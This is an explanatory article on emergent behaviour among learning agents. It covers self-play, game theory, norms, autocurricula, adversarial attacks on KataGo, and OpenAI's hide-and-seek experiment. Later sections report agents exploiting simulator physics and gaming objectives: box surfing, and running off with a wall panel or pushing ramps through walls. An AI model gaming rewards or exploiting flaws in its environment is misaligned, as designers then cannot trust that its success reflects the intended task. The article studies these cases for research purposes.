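# Emergent behaviour and culture from self-play and interaction among AI agents

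## Learning agents, games, norms and culture

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which software agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of the seekers' sight, yet they learned to drag boxes together into forts and lock them in place. Such behaviour is called emergent because it comes from learning or interaction, and nobody rewarded it directly or wrote it into the agents' instructions.

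Groups of agents have also developed signals, shared habits and ways of punishing one another that no designer planned. This raises the question of whether their builders can predict or govern such behaviour. The terms for discussing it come from machine learning, game theory and the study of human societies.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step an agent receives an observation, the part of the world its sensors pick up, and chooses an action. The world changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A hider in OpenAI's game observes the objects and players in front of it and can move, grab an object or lock one in place. Its reward is 1 when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them.

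The rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes is its policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

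G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. Because the return covers the whole run, training can make an action more likely even if it brings no immediate reward. For example, moving a box before the seekers are released brings no reward at the time, but it raises the chance of reward later, so agents can learn to do it.

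*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) shows that, from one agent's perspective, the probability of moving from one state to the next depends on the policies of all the other agents. When several agents learn at once, those policies keep changing, so an action that once earned a reward may stop earning it even though the physics of the simulated world is the same.

Self-play is a common way to train agents in such conditions. The agent plays against current or past copies of itself, training adjusts its weights based on the results, and the improved policy becomes the next opponent. Self-play needs no human examples and tends to provide opponents of about the right strength. In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) credit it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess and poker, but warn that it can settle on poor strategies and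 takes a great deal of computing.

### What the payoffs predict

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A payoff table lists the results for a small case. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff for the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff for the player who chooses the column.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game: the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

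| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against what the other players are currently doing. In rock-paper-scissors, if the column player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, then paper earns the row player ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = ¼ per round on average, while rock earns 0 and scissors loses ¼. Paper is therefore the best response, but it stops being one once the column player notices and switches to scissors.

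An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If u is a player's expected payoff, s* is its equilibrium strategy and t* is what the others play, then u(s*, t*) ≥ u(s, t*) for every alternative s. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with equal probability. Every strategy earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays this way, so neither player gains by switching.

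A coordination game rewards the players for matching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together and like two restaurants equally well:

| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players going to Luigi's is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Fabio's. The payoffs favour neither. Someone who knows the payoff table can predict that the pair will probably end up in the same place, but would need to know their history to predict which one.

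In the prisoner's dilemma the police question two suspects separately. Each can stay silent or inform on the other, and the payoffs are years in jail, written as losses:

| | Stay silent | Inform |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Inform** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who informs goes free instead of serving one year if the other stays silent, and serves three years instead of five if the other informs. Informing is therefore the best response to either choice. In the only equilibrium, both inform and serve three years, though each would serve only one if both stayed silent. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. Social dilemmas can involve more than two agents. A fishery is one example when each boat keeps the whole profit from an extra catch but all the boats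 share the loss from the shrinking stock.

An agent that meets the same partner many times can use a policy called tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. If the partner defects, the agent defects in the next round. Murphy notes that cooperation can evolve this way even among selfish agents.

Equilibrium is a natural first tool for forecasting how a group of agents will behave, but it has limits. A game may have many equilibria with very different payoffs. Computer scientists have good reason to think there is no efficient method for finding even one equilibrium in games in general. Learning agents may also never reach one, because in games like rock-paper-scissors their strategies often cycle as each side adapts to the other.

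### Convention, norm, institution and culture

A convention is a shared solution to a coordination problem that has several workable solutions. For example, when two boats on a lake meet head-on, the rule might be that both steer to the right, but steering to the left would work just as well if everyone did it.

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes David Lewis's 1969 account of convention as arguably still the received view in philosophy. For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers conformity as long as nearly all the others conform. The members must also have roughly the same preferences, and there must be another regularity they would have been equally willing to follow. This last condition excludes eating and sleeping, which everyone does but for which there is no alternative.

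Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows these things, knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Several philosophers consider this too demanding for people, and it would be an odd requirement for a small neural network. Research on AI groups usually uses a weaker one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, count an outcome as a convention if everyone expects it in an interaction where two or more actions would be equivalent.

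The villagers also throw young fish back. Each villager would earn more by keeping them, but the others shun anyone who does. This is a norm, a shared standard of conduct that group members uphold by approving or punishing one another. Shunning is a sanction, a penalty that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm or rule. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes norms from conventions by the kind of game involved. According to her book *The Grammar of Society*, conventions solve coordination games, where conformity does not clash with self-interest. Social norms apply where interests conflict but everyone could still gain, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and they turn such a game into a coordination game.

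The payoff table above shows how that can happen. Suppose the anger of friends makes informing worse by the equivalent of one and a half years in jail. If the partner stays silent, silence now amounts to 1 year and informing to 1.5, so silence is the best response. If the partner informs, silence amounts to 5 years and informing to 4.5, so informing is still best. The game now has a second equilibrium, in which both stay silent, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. If the sanction is greater than two years, silence is the best response in either case. Bicchieri does not think sanctions are essential, since people sometimes follow norms that nobody enforces. In Bicchieri's account, people comply because they expect enough others to comply, and they go back to playing selfishly once that expectation fails.

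The border between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis thought conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach those who depart from them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that a group could follow a Lewisian convention without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. In experiments with AI agents, the practical test is whether a deviant loses only because it fails to match the others, which indicates a convention, or whether other agents make an extra effort to punish it, which indicates something closer to a norm.

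An institution is a system of rules, with ways of making and enforcing them, that changes the incentives of a group's members. The village creates one when it votes for a catch limit and appoints a warden to fine those who exceed it. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argue in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* that an individual cannot escape a social dilemma by acting alone, since one boat's restraint makes no difference to the fish stock, and that an institution can work because it changes many people's incentives at once. But each villager would like the others to pay for the warden, which creates a second social dilemma.

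Culture is behaviour that agents learn from one another and pass on, so it can outlast the agents that started it. If the village ties its nets with a particular knot, and children still learn it from their parents long after its inventor has died, the knot is part of the village's culture. It need not be a convention or a norm, since villagers may use it simply because it is the best knot, and they need not punish anyone who ties another. But a convention or norm that newcomers learn from older members is also part of the culture. An experimenter can test whether a group of AI agents has a culture in this sense by replacing its members one by one and seeing which behaviours remain.

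The four terms in this section's title were developed to describe people. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly aims to teach readers to question claims that apply human concepts to groups of AI models. Here, saying that agents follow a norm describes what they do and how others respond, without implying that they feel guilt or a sense of duty.

### Three kinds of system

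Writing on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, often uses "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as a model grows. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) examines this usage critically. When applied to group behaviour, the term refers to what learning and interaction add, and how much they add depends on what the agents started with.

The hide-and-seek agents started with random weights in a simulated world and had never read anything about shelters. They learned all their behaviour through reward and interaction with one another, and training stored it in their weights. This behaviour is "emergent" in the plainest sense. The designers provided movable boxes and an action for locking them, but not the idea of a fort. Other work of this kind has also produced social behaviour. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*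 (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which general-purpose learning methods, with no built-in tendency to imitate, led agents to copy more skilled ones because copying increased their reward.

**Language models trained further by playing or competing.** After learning from text, a language model can go through reinforcement learning with rewards from games. This changes its weights, as it did for the hide-and-seek agents, but the language model starts with human knowledge about games, bargaining and deceit. Ferrarotti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which self-play in zero-sum games improved language models' reasoning without human-made examples. A skill that appears after such training may be new, or the model may already have had it and now use it more often. Calling the skill emergent therefore requires a comparison with the same model before the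 games began.

Many recent studies use language model agents, which are language models run in a loop with memory and tools so that they can act and respond to others. Each agent's weights stay fixed during the experiment, but the text it is given changes. This text consists of its instructions, the messages it has received and the notes it has kept. Behaviour that develops in this way can disappear when the text is lost, unless the agents carry a record forward.

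Ferrarotti and colleagues call the result second-order emergence. Each model's actions draw on what it learned from its training text, while the group's overall pattern comes from the interaction. Flint Ashery and colleagues similarly speak of emergence when local interactions alone coordinate a whole population without any central authority. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, proposes a statistical test for whether a set of models forms an integrated group or only a collection of individuals.

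Language models have already been trained on text about human societies, including research on how conventions form. When a group of them adopts a shared rule, the rule may have emerged from their interaction or may reproduce a pattern from the training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the two can look the same from outside. Policies trained from scratch avoid this problem, but they are much less similar to the AI systems people now use.

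The inherited knowledge could help with prediction. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that systems trained to imitate human language turned out far less alien than researchers had once expected reinforcement learning agents to be. If they are right, social scientists could use what they know about people to make a first forecast of how groups of language models will behave. The argument weakens as companies add more reinforcement learning on top of the imitation, and the resemblance to people was never complete. Flint Ashery and colleagues point to experiments on the prisoner's dilemma in which language models behaved differently from both typical people and the rational players of game theory.

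## How agents create new tasks for one another

An agent that trains alone in a fixed world eventually runs out of things to learn. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a solitaire game on a 19-by-19 grid, in which the player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once a learner finds it, further practice teaches it nothing. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for millennia.

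Researchers can keep a single agent learning by building new environments for it, but this is slow work. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem" and propose the autocurriculum as a solution. An autocurriculum is a sequence of new challenges that adapting agents create for one another, without a designer setting the tasks. They define a challenge as a change in how well a policy does compared with the alternatives. In a zero-sum game, one player creates a challenge for the other by changing strategy, if the change alters the other's best response. This challenge is exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the learner. Challenges can also arise inside a group whose members have conflicting interests.

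In most games, unlike rock-paper-scissors, a player must learn to carry out the strategy it chooses. A hider may do best by blocking a doorway, but it can only move, grab and lock, so it has to learn a sequence of these actions that gets a box into the doorway in time. Leibo and colleagues therefore separate the strategic choice from the implementation policy, the learned sequence of basic actions that carries it out. When the seekers change strategy, the hider may need a different response, and so new skills.

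Learning alongside other agents affects how an agent discovers new behaviour. An agent that always takes the action it currently rates best may never find a better one, so designers usually make it try others at random. Random trials almost never produce a long and useful sequence of actions. But an agent can reach new situations without deliberately experimenting if the agents around it are also learning. It keeps doing what has worked, the others adapt, its reward falls, and training moves it towards something else. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation. It can free an agent from a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. Their paper is a manifesto and reports no experiment of its own, so the evidence must come from systems that train this way.

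### The self-play loop

Self-play is the simplest way to produce an autocurriculum. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Start with a policy, often a neural network with random weights, and store a copy.
2. Sample an opponent from the store. In the most basic version this is always the latest copy.
3. Play many games between the current policy and that opponent.
4. Update the weights so that actions which led to wins become more likely.
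5. Store a copy of the updated policy and return to step 2.

Programs for Go and chess add a search to step 3. David Wu, who created the open-source Go program KataGo, describes the process in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* (2026), an edited podcast interview. Given a board position, the network lists plausible moves and estimates who will win. The search plays out the promising moves and uses the network to judge the resulting positions, so it chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

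The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that self-play arranges the training examples from easy to hard, because early opponents make crude mistakes and later ones make only subtle ones. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch through self-play, rediscovered several joseki, the standard sequences that human experts play in the corners. Later in training it dropped some of them for new variations.

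### Cycling and forgetting

Self-play can also run for a long time without producing a better player. Suppose agents are learning rock-paper-scissors, and the store of opponents holds only the latest policy, which always plays rock. Training finds the best response, paper. Paper becomes the opponent, so training finds scissors, and after that rock again. A graph of each new policy's results against its predecessor would show it winning every game, even though the fourth policy is identical to the first.

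Exploitability is a more informative measure. It is how much more a best response earns against a policy than it would earn against perfect play. Always playing the same move has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible in rock-paper-scissors, while choosing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. The learner in the example keeps facing the same challenges and never gets closer to 0. In some other games, learning follows a chaotic path instead of a regular circle.

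Whether this happens depends on the game. In *GARIP* (2026), researchers froze a trained policy and then trained a new opponent to beat it. Basic self-play produced the hardest policy to exploit in a game where it did not cycle among strategies, and the new opponent won only about a quarter of the time. In games where it did cycle, the researchers got better results by tying the learner to a running average of its past policies.

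A learner that forgets can cycle through the same strategies even when one policy could beat all its past opponents. A network uses the same weights for every opponent, so training against the current one can overwrite what it learned from an earlier one. If opponents stop using an attack, the defence against it may decay until the attack works again. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, even perfect memory would not give the learner a winning move, because no single move beats both rock and paper.

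### Pools, response oracles and leagues

The usual protection against forgetting is to train against a large, varied pool of past policies as well as the latest one. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes training a controller either against only the newest adversary or against one drawn at random from all the earlier ones at the start of each episode.

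A pool helps with cycling too, but sampling from it equally can be slow. If the pool holds one rock policy and one paper policy, paper averages ½ against it, scissors 0 and rock −½, so the learner adds a second paper policy. Over many rounds, the shares of the three moves in the pool approach a third each.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a more selective method, policy-space response oracles. It keeps a table of the average results between the policies in the pool. In each round, it uses the table to calculate an equilibrium mix of those policies, trains a new policy to do as well as possible against that mix, and adds the new policy to the pool. The opponents do not change while the new policy trains, so the method can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

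In rock-paper-scissors, this method needs only two additions. If the pool starts with rock, the best response is paper. In a pool of rock and paper, paper never loses, so the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response is scissors. Once the pool has all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No policy beats that mix, so the process stops. Training only against the latest policy is the same method with all the weight on the newest policy, so it never stops.

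In larger games, the new policy is only an approximate best response, and filling in the table takes a lot of computation as the pool grows. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) adapts the method to policies that a language model writes as code.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of many agents. Some of them, called exploiters, had to find weaknesses in the others but did not need to be good all-round players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) interprets the exploiters as a way to cover strategies that beat one another in a cycle, and proposes an explanation of when a learner needs such a league.

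### Which games contain long cycles

A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that most games people enjoy are partly transitive and partly cyclic, in proportions that vary with skill. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The few strategies that lose to almost everything are at the bottom. The middle is wide because average players have many styles, each with its own weaknesses. The shape narrows towards the top, where results depend more on skill and less on style.

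"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then there are 2ⁿ numbered strategies that work as follows. Each player signals the number of its strategy, reads its opponent's number, and then deliberately wins or loses according to a table fixed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all 2ⁿ strategies. In Go, the order in which a player fills the 180 points on one half of the board can carry log₂(180!) bits, or roughly 1,000, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

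Nobody plays Go like this, and the proof does not show that cycles become rarer among strong players. Czarnecki and colleagues relied on experiments with nine games to show that. For each game, they generated about 1,000 artificial players, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead, and included some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mix of strategies, removed those strategies as a group, and repeated the process with the rest until none remained. The groups were largest at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Some games that theorists invented do not fit this pattern. In Blotto, in which players divide their forces among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as skill increased.

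A further experiment tested how large a pool of strategies has to be. It started with a pool of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the pool on average. With small pools, training cycled among strategies. Above a critical size, it reached the strongest strategy in almost every case. A fully transitive game needed a pool of only one, while no pool was large enough for a game called Disc.

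If this account is right, self-play should become more reliable as players get stronger. A Go program far above human level should be past most of the cycles.

### Gaps in superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo. They trained an adversary much as KataGo had been trained, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

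The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second adversary found the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo doesn't recognise that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. This adversary won all 1,048 of its test games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 72% of games against the original program, even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

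The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that Go becomes mostly transitive at high levels of skill. It might instead mean that KataGo is further from perfect play than its results against people suggest. In either case, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled players from search programs that nobody had trained to find one opponent's weakness, so their experiment could easily have missed such strategies.

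In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about defending Go programs, a KataGo developer explained that ring-shaped groups rarely occur in self-play. The network therefore trains on few examples, and what it learns from ordinary groups does not carry over to rings. Self-play is poor at correcting this error because both players share it. If neither player detects that a ring is vulnerable, neither will attack it, and the error will not lose games.

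*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to defend KataGo against the cyclic attack. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of self-play games from positions that contained the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns to train against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives the results when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. KataGo needs far fewer to play at a superhuman level, and the researchers estimate that the transformer reaches top human level at 32,768.

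| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Cyclic positions added to self-play | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used versions of the cyclic attack. The nine-round defender could still beat all eight earlier attackers it had trained against, so forgetting does not explain its losses. It lost to variations that people would find no harder to handle. The defence did make attacks harder. A separate attacker that trained from an early checkpoint won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

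In the podcast interview, which Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because developers added many more examples by hand. But Wu considers the underlying research problem unsolved. Ring-shaped groups can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for examples to cover them all, whereas people can usually grasp the idea from a few.

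### When challenges accumulate

In a game with few strategies, an autocurriculum soon settles at an equilibrium or starts cycling through the same strategies. Go and chess have so many strategies that self-play can keep finding new ones for a long time. The learner must retain what it gained from earlier challenges for those discoveries to build on one another. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles through an exceptionally long cultural memory. In self-play, a pool of past policies similarly helps the learner retain earlier gains.

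A learner can safely stop using some old strategies, but it needs to keep the ability to beat them. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, favoured certain openings midway through training and later abandoned them, presumably because it had found better ones.

The pool of opponents must also be varied enough. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if the pool contains every strategy in one equilibrium group, any new policy that beats the whole pool must belong to a higher group. If some of those strategies are missing, the new policy may win without being better overall. In a game as large as Go, nobody can calculate the necessary pool size in advance, because that would require examining every possible line of play.

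Even in a large pool, all the agents may descend from one network and share the same weakness. New challenges then have to come from agents with a different history or a different goal, such as the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. Finding these challenges can take a lot of computing power. In the nine-round defence of KataGo, Tseng and colleagues spent 18 times as much computing power on finding attacks as on learning to resist them. They suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks, or methods such as policy-space response oracles, might fix the remaining weaknesses.

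## Hide-and-seek and the strategies its designers did not plan

Agents in a simulated physical world can act in more ways than a Go player, who can only place stones, and competition can lead them to learn skills that the rules don't describe. Baker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, from 2018 and 2019, in which such agents learned sumo wrestling and soccer. The skills in those games were mostly ways of moving a body or a ball. The hide-and-seek experiment, published in 2019, added objects that agents could move and fix in place, so they could also learn to use tools.

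### The rules and the rewards

Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. One to three hiders and one to three seekers start in a play area with walls, rooms, movable boxes and ramps, and the software generates a new layout for every game. For the first 40% of the game, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. The hiders can use this preparation phase to run away or rearrange the objects.

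In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders earn 1 if all of them are hidden and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. Because teammates share the reward, a fully hidden hider still loses points while another hider is exposed, so it gains by helping to shelter the whole team.

Either team can grab and lock objects, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The software gives each agent the positions of the objects and players in its line of sight rather than camera images. Each agent acts on its own observations and memory.

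The reward consists only of points based on visibility and a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Any use of the boxes and ramps must therefore come from its effect on who sees whom.

### Six stages

Baker and colleagues identified six stages. Each stage changed which strategies earned the other team rewards. The episode counts are approximate totals from the start of training.

| Stage | Episodes | What the agents learned | Effect on the other team |
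|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run | Hiders need cover |
| Forts | 25 million | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them | Seekers can no longer see or reach the hiders |
| Ramps | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against a wall and climb over | Walls alone stop protecting the hiders |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | Seekers can no longer bring a ramp to the fort |
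| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the fort and drop in | Any unlocked box becomes a threat |
| Surf defence | Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before the seekers can move | Seekers have nothing to ride |

The seekers took 75 million episodes after the first forts appeared to start using ramps, but the hiders needed only about 10 million more to learn the defence. The hiders must deal with the ramps and build their fort within the same 96 steps, which favours teams that divide the work.

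Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. The hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only useful tool. About 270 million episodes later, the seekers found a new strategy. They could not move a locked ramp but could still climb it, so they brought a box to the ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it back to the fort. OpenAI wrote in its account of the experiment that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

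The researchers could not have identified this sequence from rewards alone. In a zero-sum game, a flat reward curve can mean that both teams are improving at the same rate or that neither is improving, so they also tracked how the agents moved and locked objects. These measurements still need interpretation, because the distance a box travels does not show whether it ended up somewhere useful.

### What the result depended on

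Training needed large batches as well as the simple objective to produce all six stages. A batch is the experience the system collects before each update to the network's weights. OpenAI found that training reached ramp defence in 34 hours with the standard batch size of 64,000, but never reached it within the allotted number of episodes with batches of 8,000 or 16,000. From 32,000 upwards, larger batches made training much faster in hours but did not greatly change the number of episodes needed. A plausible reason for the threshold is that successful tool use is rare early in training, so a small batch contains too few examples of it to outweigh the noise.

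Training also used a value function, a second network that estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation. Training compares the actual outcome with this estimate to judge whether an action went better than expected. Baker and colleagues gave the value function information about the whole world, including objects and players hidden from the agent. Suppose a hider locks a box just as a seeker it cannot see comes round a corner. If the value function had only the hider's view, its estimate would not account for the seeker, and the hider's loss might count against locking boxes. With full information, it can help attribute the loss to the seeker instead. The agents' policies never received the hidden information, so they could play without it once training ended.

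The third requirement was variety in the worlds. Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less randomness in features such as the layout, the starting positions and the objects. The number of stages fell from six to two in the most restricted setting. Agents in a fixed world may get by with one memorised routine, so they have less need to learn skills that work with whatever boxes are nearby.

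The hide-and-seek agents built shelters because an opponent made shelters useful, not simply because there were objects to move. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents in the same kind of world with count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. These agents moved boxes to new positions, as the reward encouraged, but with no apparent purpose. When the researchers counted more features of the world as part of the state, the agents handled the boxes in even less meaningful ways.

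### Invention or exploiting a flaw

Box surfing depends on a feature of the simulator that real physics does not share. A person standing on a box cannot steadily drive it across a floor by pulling on it, because the box pulls back on the person with equal force and the two forces cancel. Only a force from outside the pair can keep them moving. In the simulator, however, the action for moving applies a force directly to the agent's body, even when the agent is not touching the ground. If the agent is also grabbing the box beneath it, the two move as one object. With a movement force F, friction f under the box, and masses m for the agent and M for the box, their acceleration is roughly

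a = (F − f) / (m + M)

The box therefore slides whenever F is greater than f. For a real rider, F would be an internal force and would drop out of the equation.

The agents found other loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes an early version of the game with no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall panel and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the play area and added the penalty for leaving it. The hiders later learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle to make it pass through the wall, so the seekers could not use it.

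Baker and colleagues counted box surfing as the fifth stage of emergent strategy, but they also gave it as an example of the agents' great skill at exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment. They wanted future research to find ways of building environments without such unwanted behaviour.

Training does not distinguish between strategies the designers wanted and ones they did not, since both bring reward. Dharna and colleagues make the distinction by what the designers wanted, which was strategies a person might try in the same game. They also separate gaming the objective, where an agent scores well without doing what the designers meant, from exploiting the environment, where it reaches the intended goal by unintended means. A seeker that surfs on a box is exploiting the environment, because it does find the hiders. The agents that run endlessly are harder to classify,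 and Dharna and colleagues note that the fix for this behaviour changed both the reward and the environment.

A behaviour can surprise its designers without being a flaw. Baker and colleagues also tried a variant of the game with food to protect, and expected the hiders to build large forts around it. The hiders walled in the seekers instead. Walling in either the food or the seekers keeps the two apart, so the hiders had found a sound solution that the designers had overlooked, without exploiting faulty physics.

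A more useful test is whether the strategy would still work in the world that the simulator is meant to represent. Building forts, using ramps and walling in seekers would all work there. Box surfing and moving ramps through walls would not, and a robot trained on them would have learned something false about objects. Endless running would also work, since a real hider could carry a board across an open field, so the fault there was in the game's design, not its physics. The last two of the six stages both depend on a flaw in the physics, because seekers ride boxes in the fifth and hiders lock the boxes in the sixth to stop them.

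A flaw can still keep the autocurriculum going if the other team can counter it. Box surfing gave the hiders a new problem, which they solved with actions they already had. The seekers could not counter endless running, so the hiders always won and neither team had much left to learn.

### How general the skills were

An agent that builds a fort in one game may have learned how to build, or only how to win that game. To find out, Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks:

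- count objects after they have moved out of sight
- lock a box and return to the starting point
- lock several boxes in the correct order
- place boxes to match a blueprint
- build a shelter around an object

The researchers trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five tasks and compared them with agents that started from random weights and agents that had first trained with count-based exploration. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher than both on three of the tasks, but by small margins.

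These gains are modest for agents that had played hundreds of millions of games with the same boxes. OpenAI pointed out that the agents could place objects precisely when building a shelter in hide-and-seek, but could not use that skill in other contexts after a little further training. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents had reused what they had learned about perceiving the world, such as how to represent a box's position, but not the skill of building. They thought the network's skills were entangled and therefore hard to adapt separately.

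The results are a reason for caution about the word "tool". A person who has learned to wall off a doorway can usually wall off something else, but these agents needed retraining and gained little from their experience. The experiment shows that competition can produce long, effective sequences of actions with objects, but it is much weaker evidence that the agents had a general idea of what a box or a ramp is for. OpenAI hoped that agents would learn more general skills in more varied worlds, where they need the same skill in many contexts.

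### Later reproductions and shortcuts

In the closest reproduction, published four years later as *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) used the original environment settings, network design and training parameters on their own distributed training system. Their agents went through chasing, forts, ramps and ramp defence in the same order, and reached ramp defence up to five times faster than OpenAI had reported. On a map twice the size, with the same computing power, the agents still learned ramp defence but took almost twice as long.

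This is good evidence that the first four stages were not an accident of OpenAI's software. It does not confirm the last two, because the comparison ends at ramp defence. The work was not fully independent, since Yi Wu co-wrote both papers. Mei and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment on other publicly available training systems, but none could handle the scale.

Scale has since become less of an obstacle. In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the game to run entirely on a graphics processor, where it simulated 1.9 million steps per second. They estimated that one consumer graphics card could complete the full sequence of stages, 115 billion steps or about 480 million games, in about a day and a half. They based this estimate on the simulator's speed and preliminary training tests,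 and did not report a completed run.

Another way to reduce the training needed is to change where the games start. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player earns a reward only by winning n rounds in a row. Random play succeeds once in 3ⁿ games, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds, so a learner that always starts from round one almost never receives the reward. If it practises the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the practice it needs grows only in proportion to n.

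Chen, Wu and colleagues applied this idea to a simpler version of hide-and-seek with a single room in one corner. Their method stores situations from earlier games and starts new games from some of them. It favours situations where the agents' estimates of future reward differ or are changing quickly. For example, while the hiders were learning to build forts, it often started games with a hider already near a box. The agents went through all four stages of this version with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

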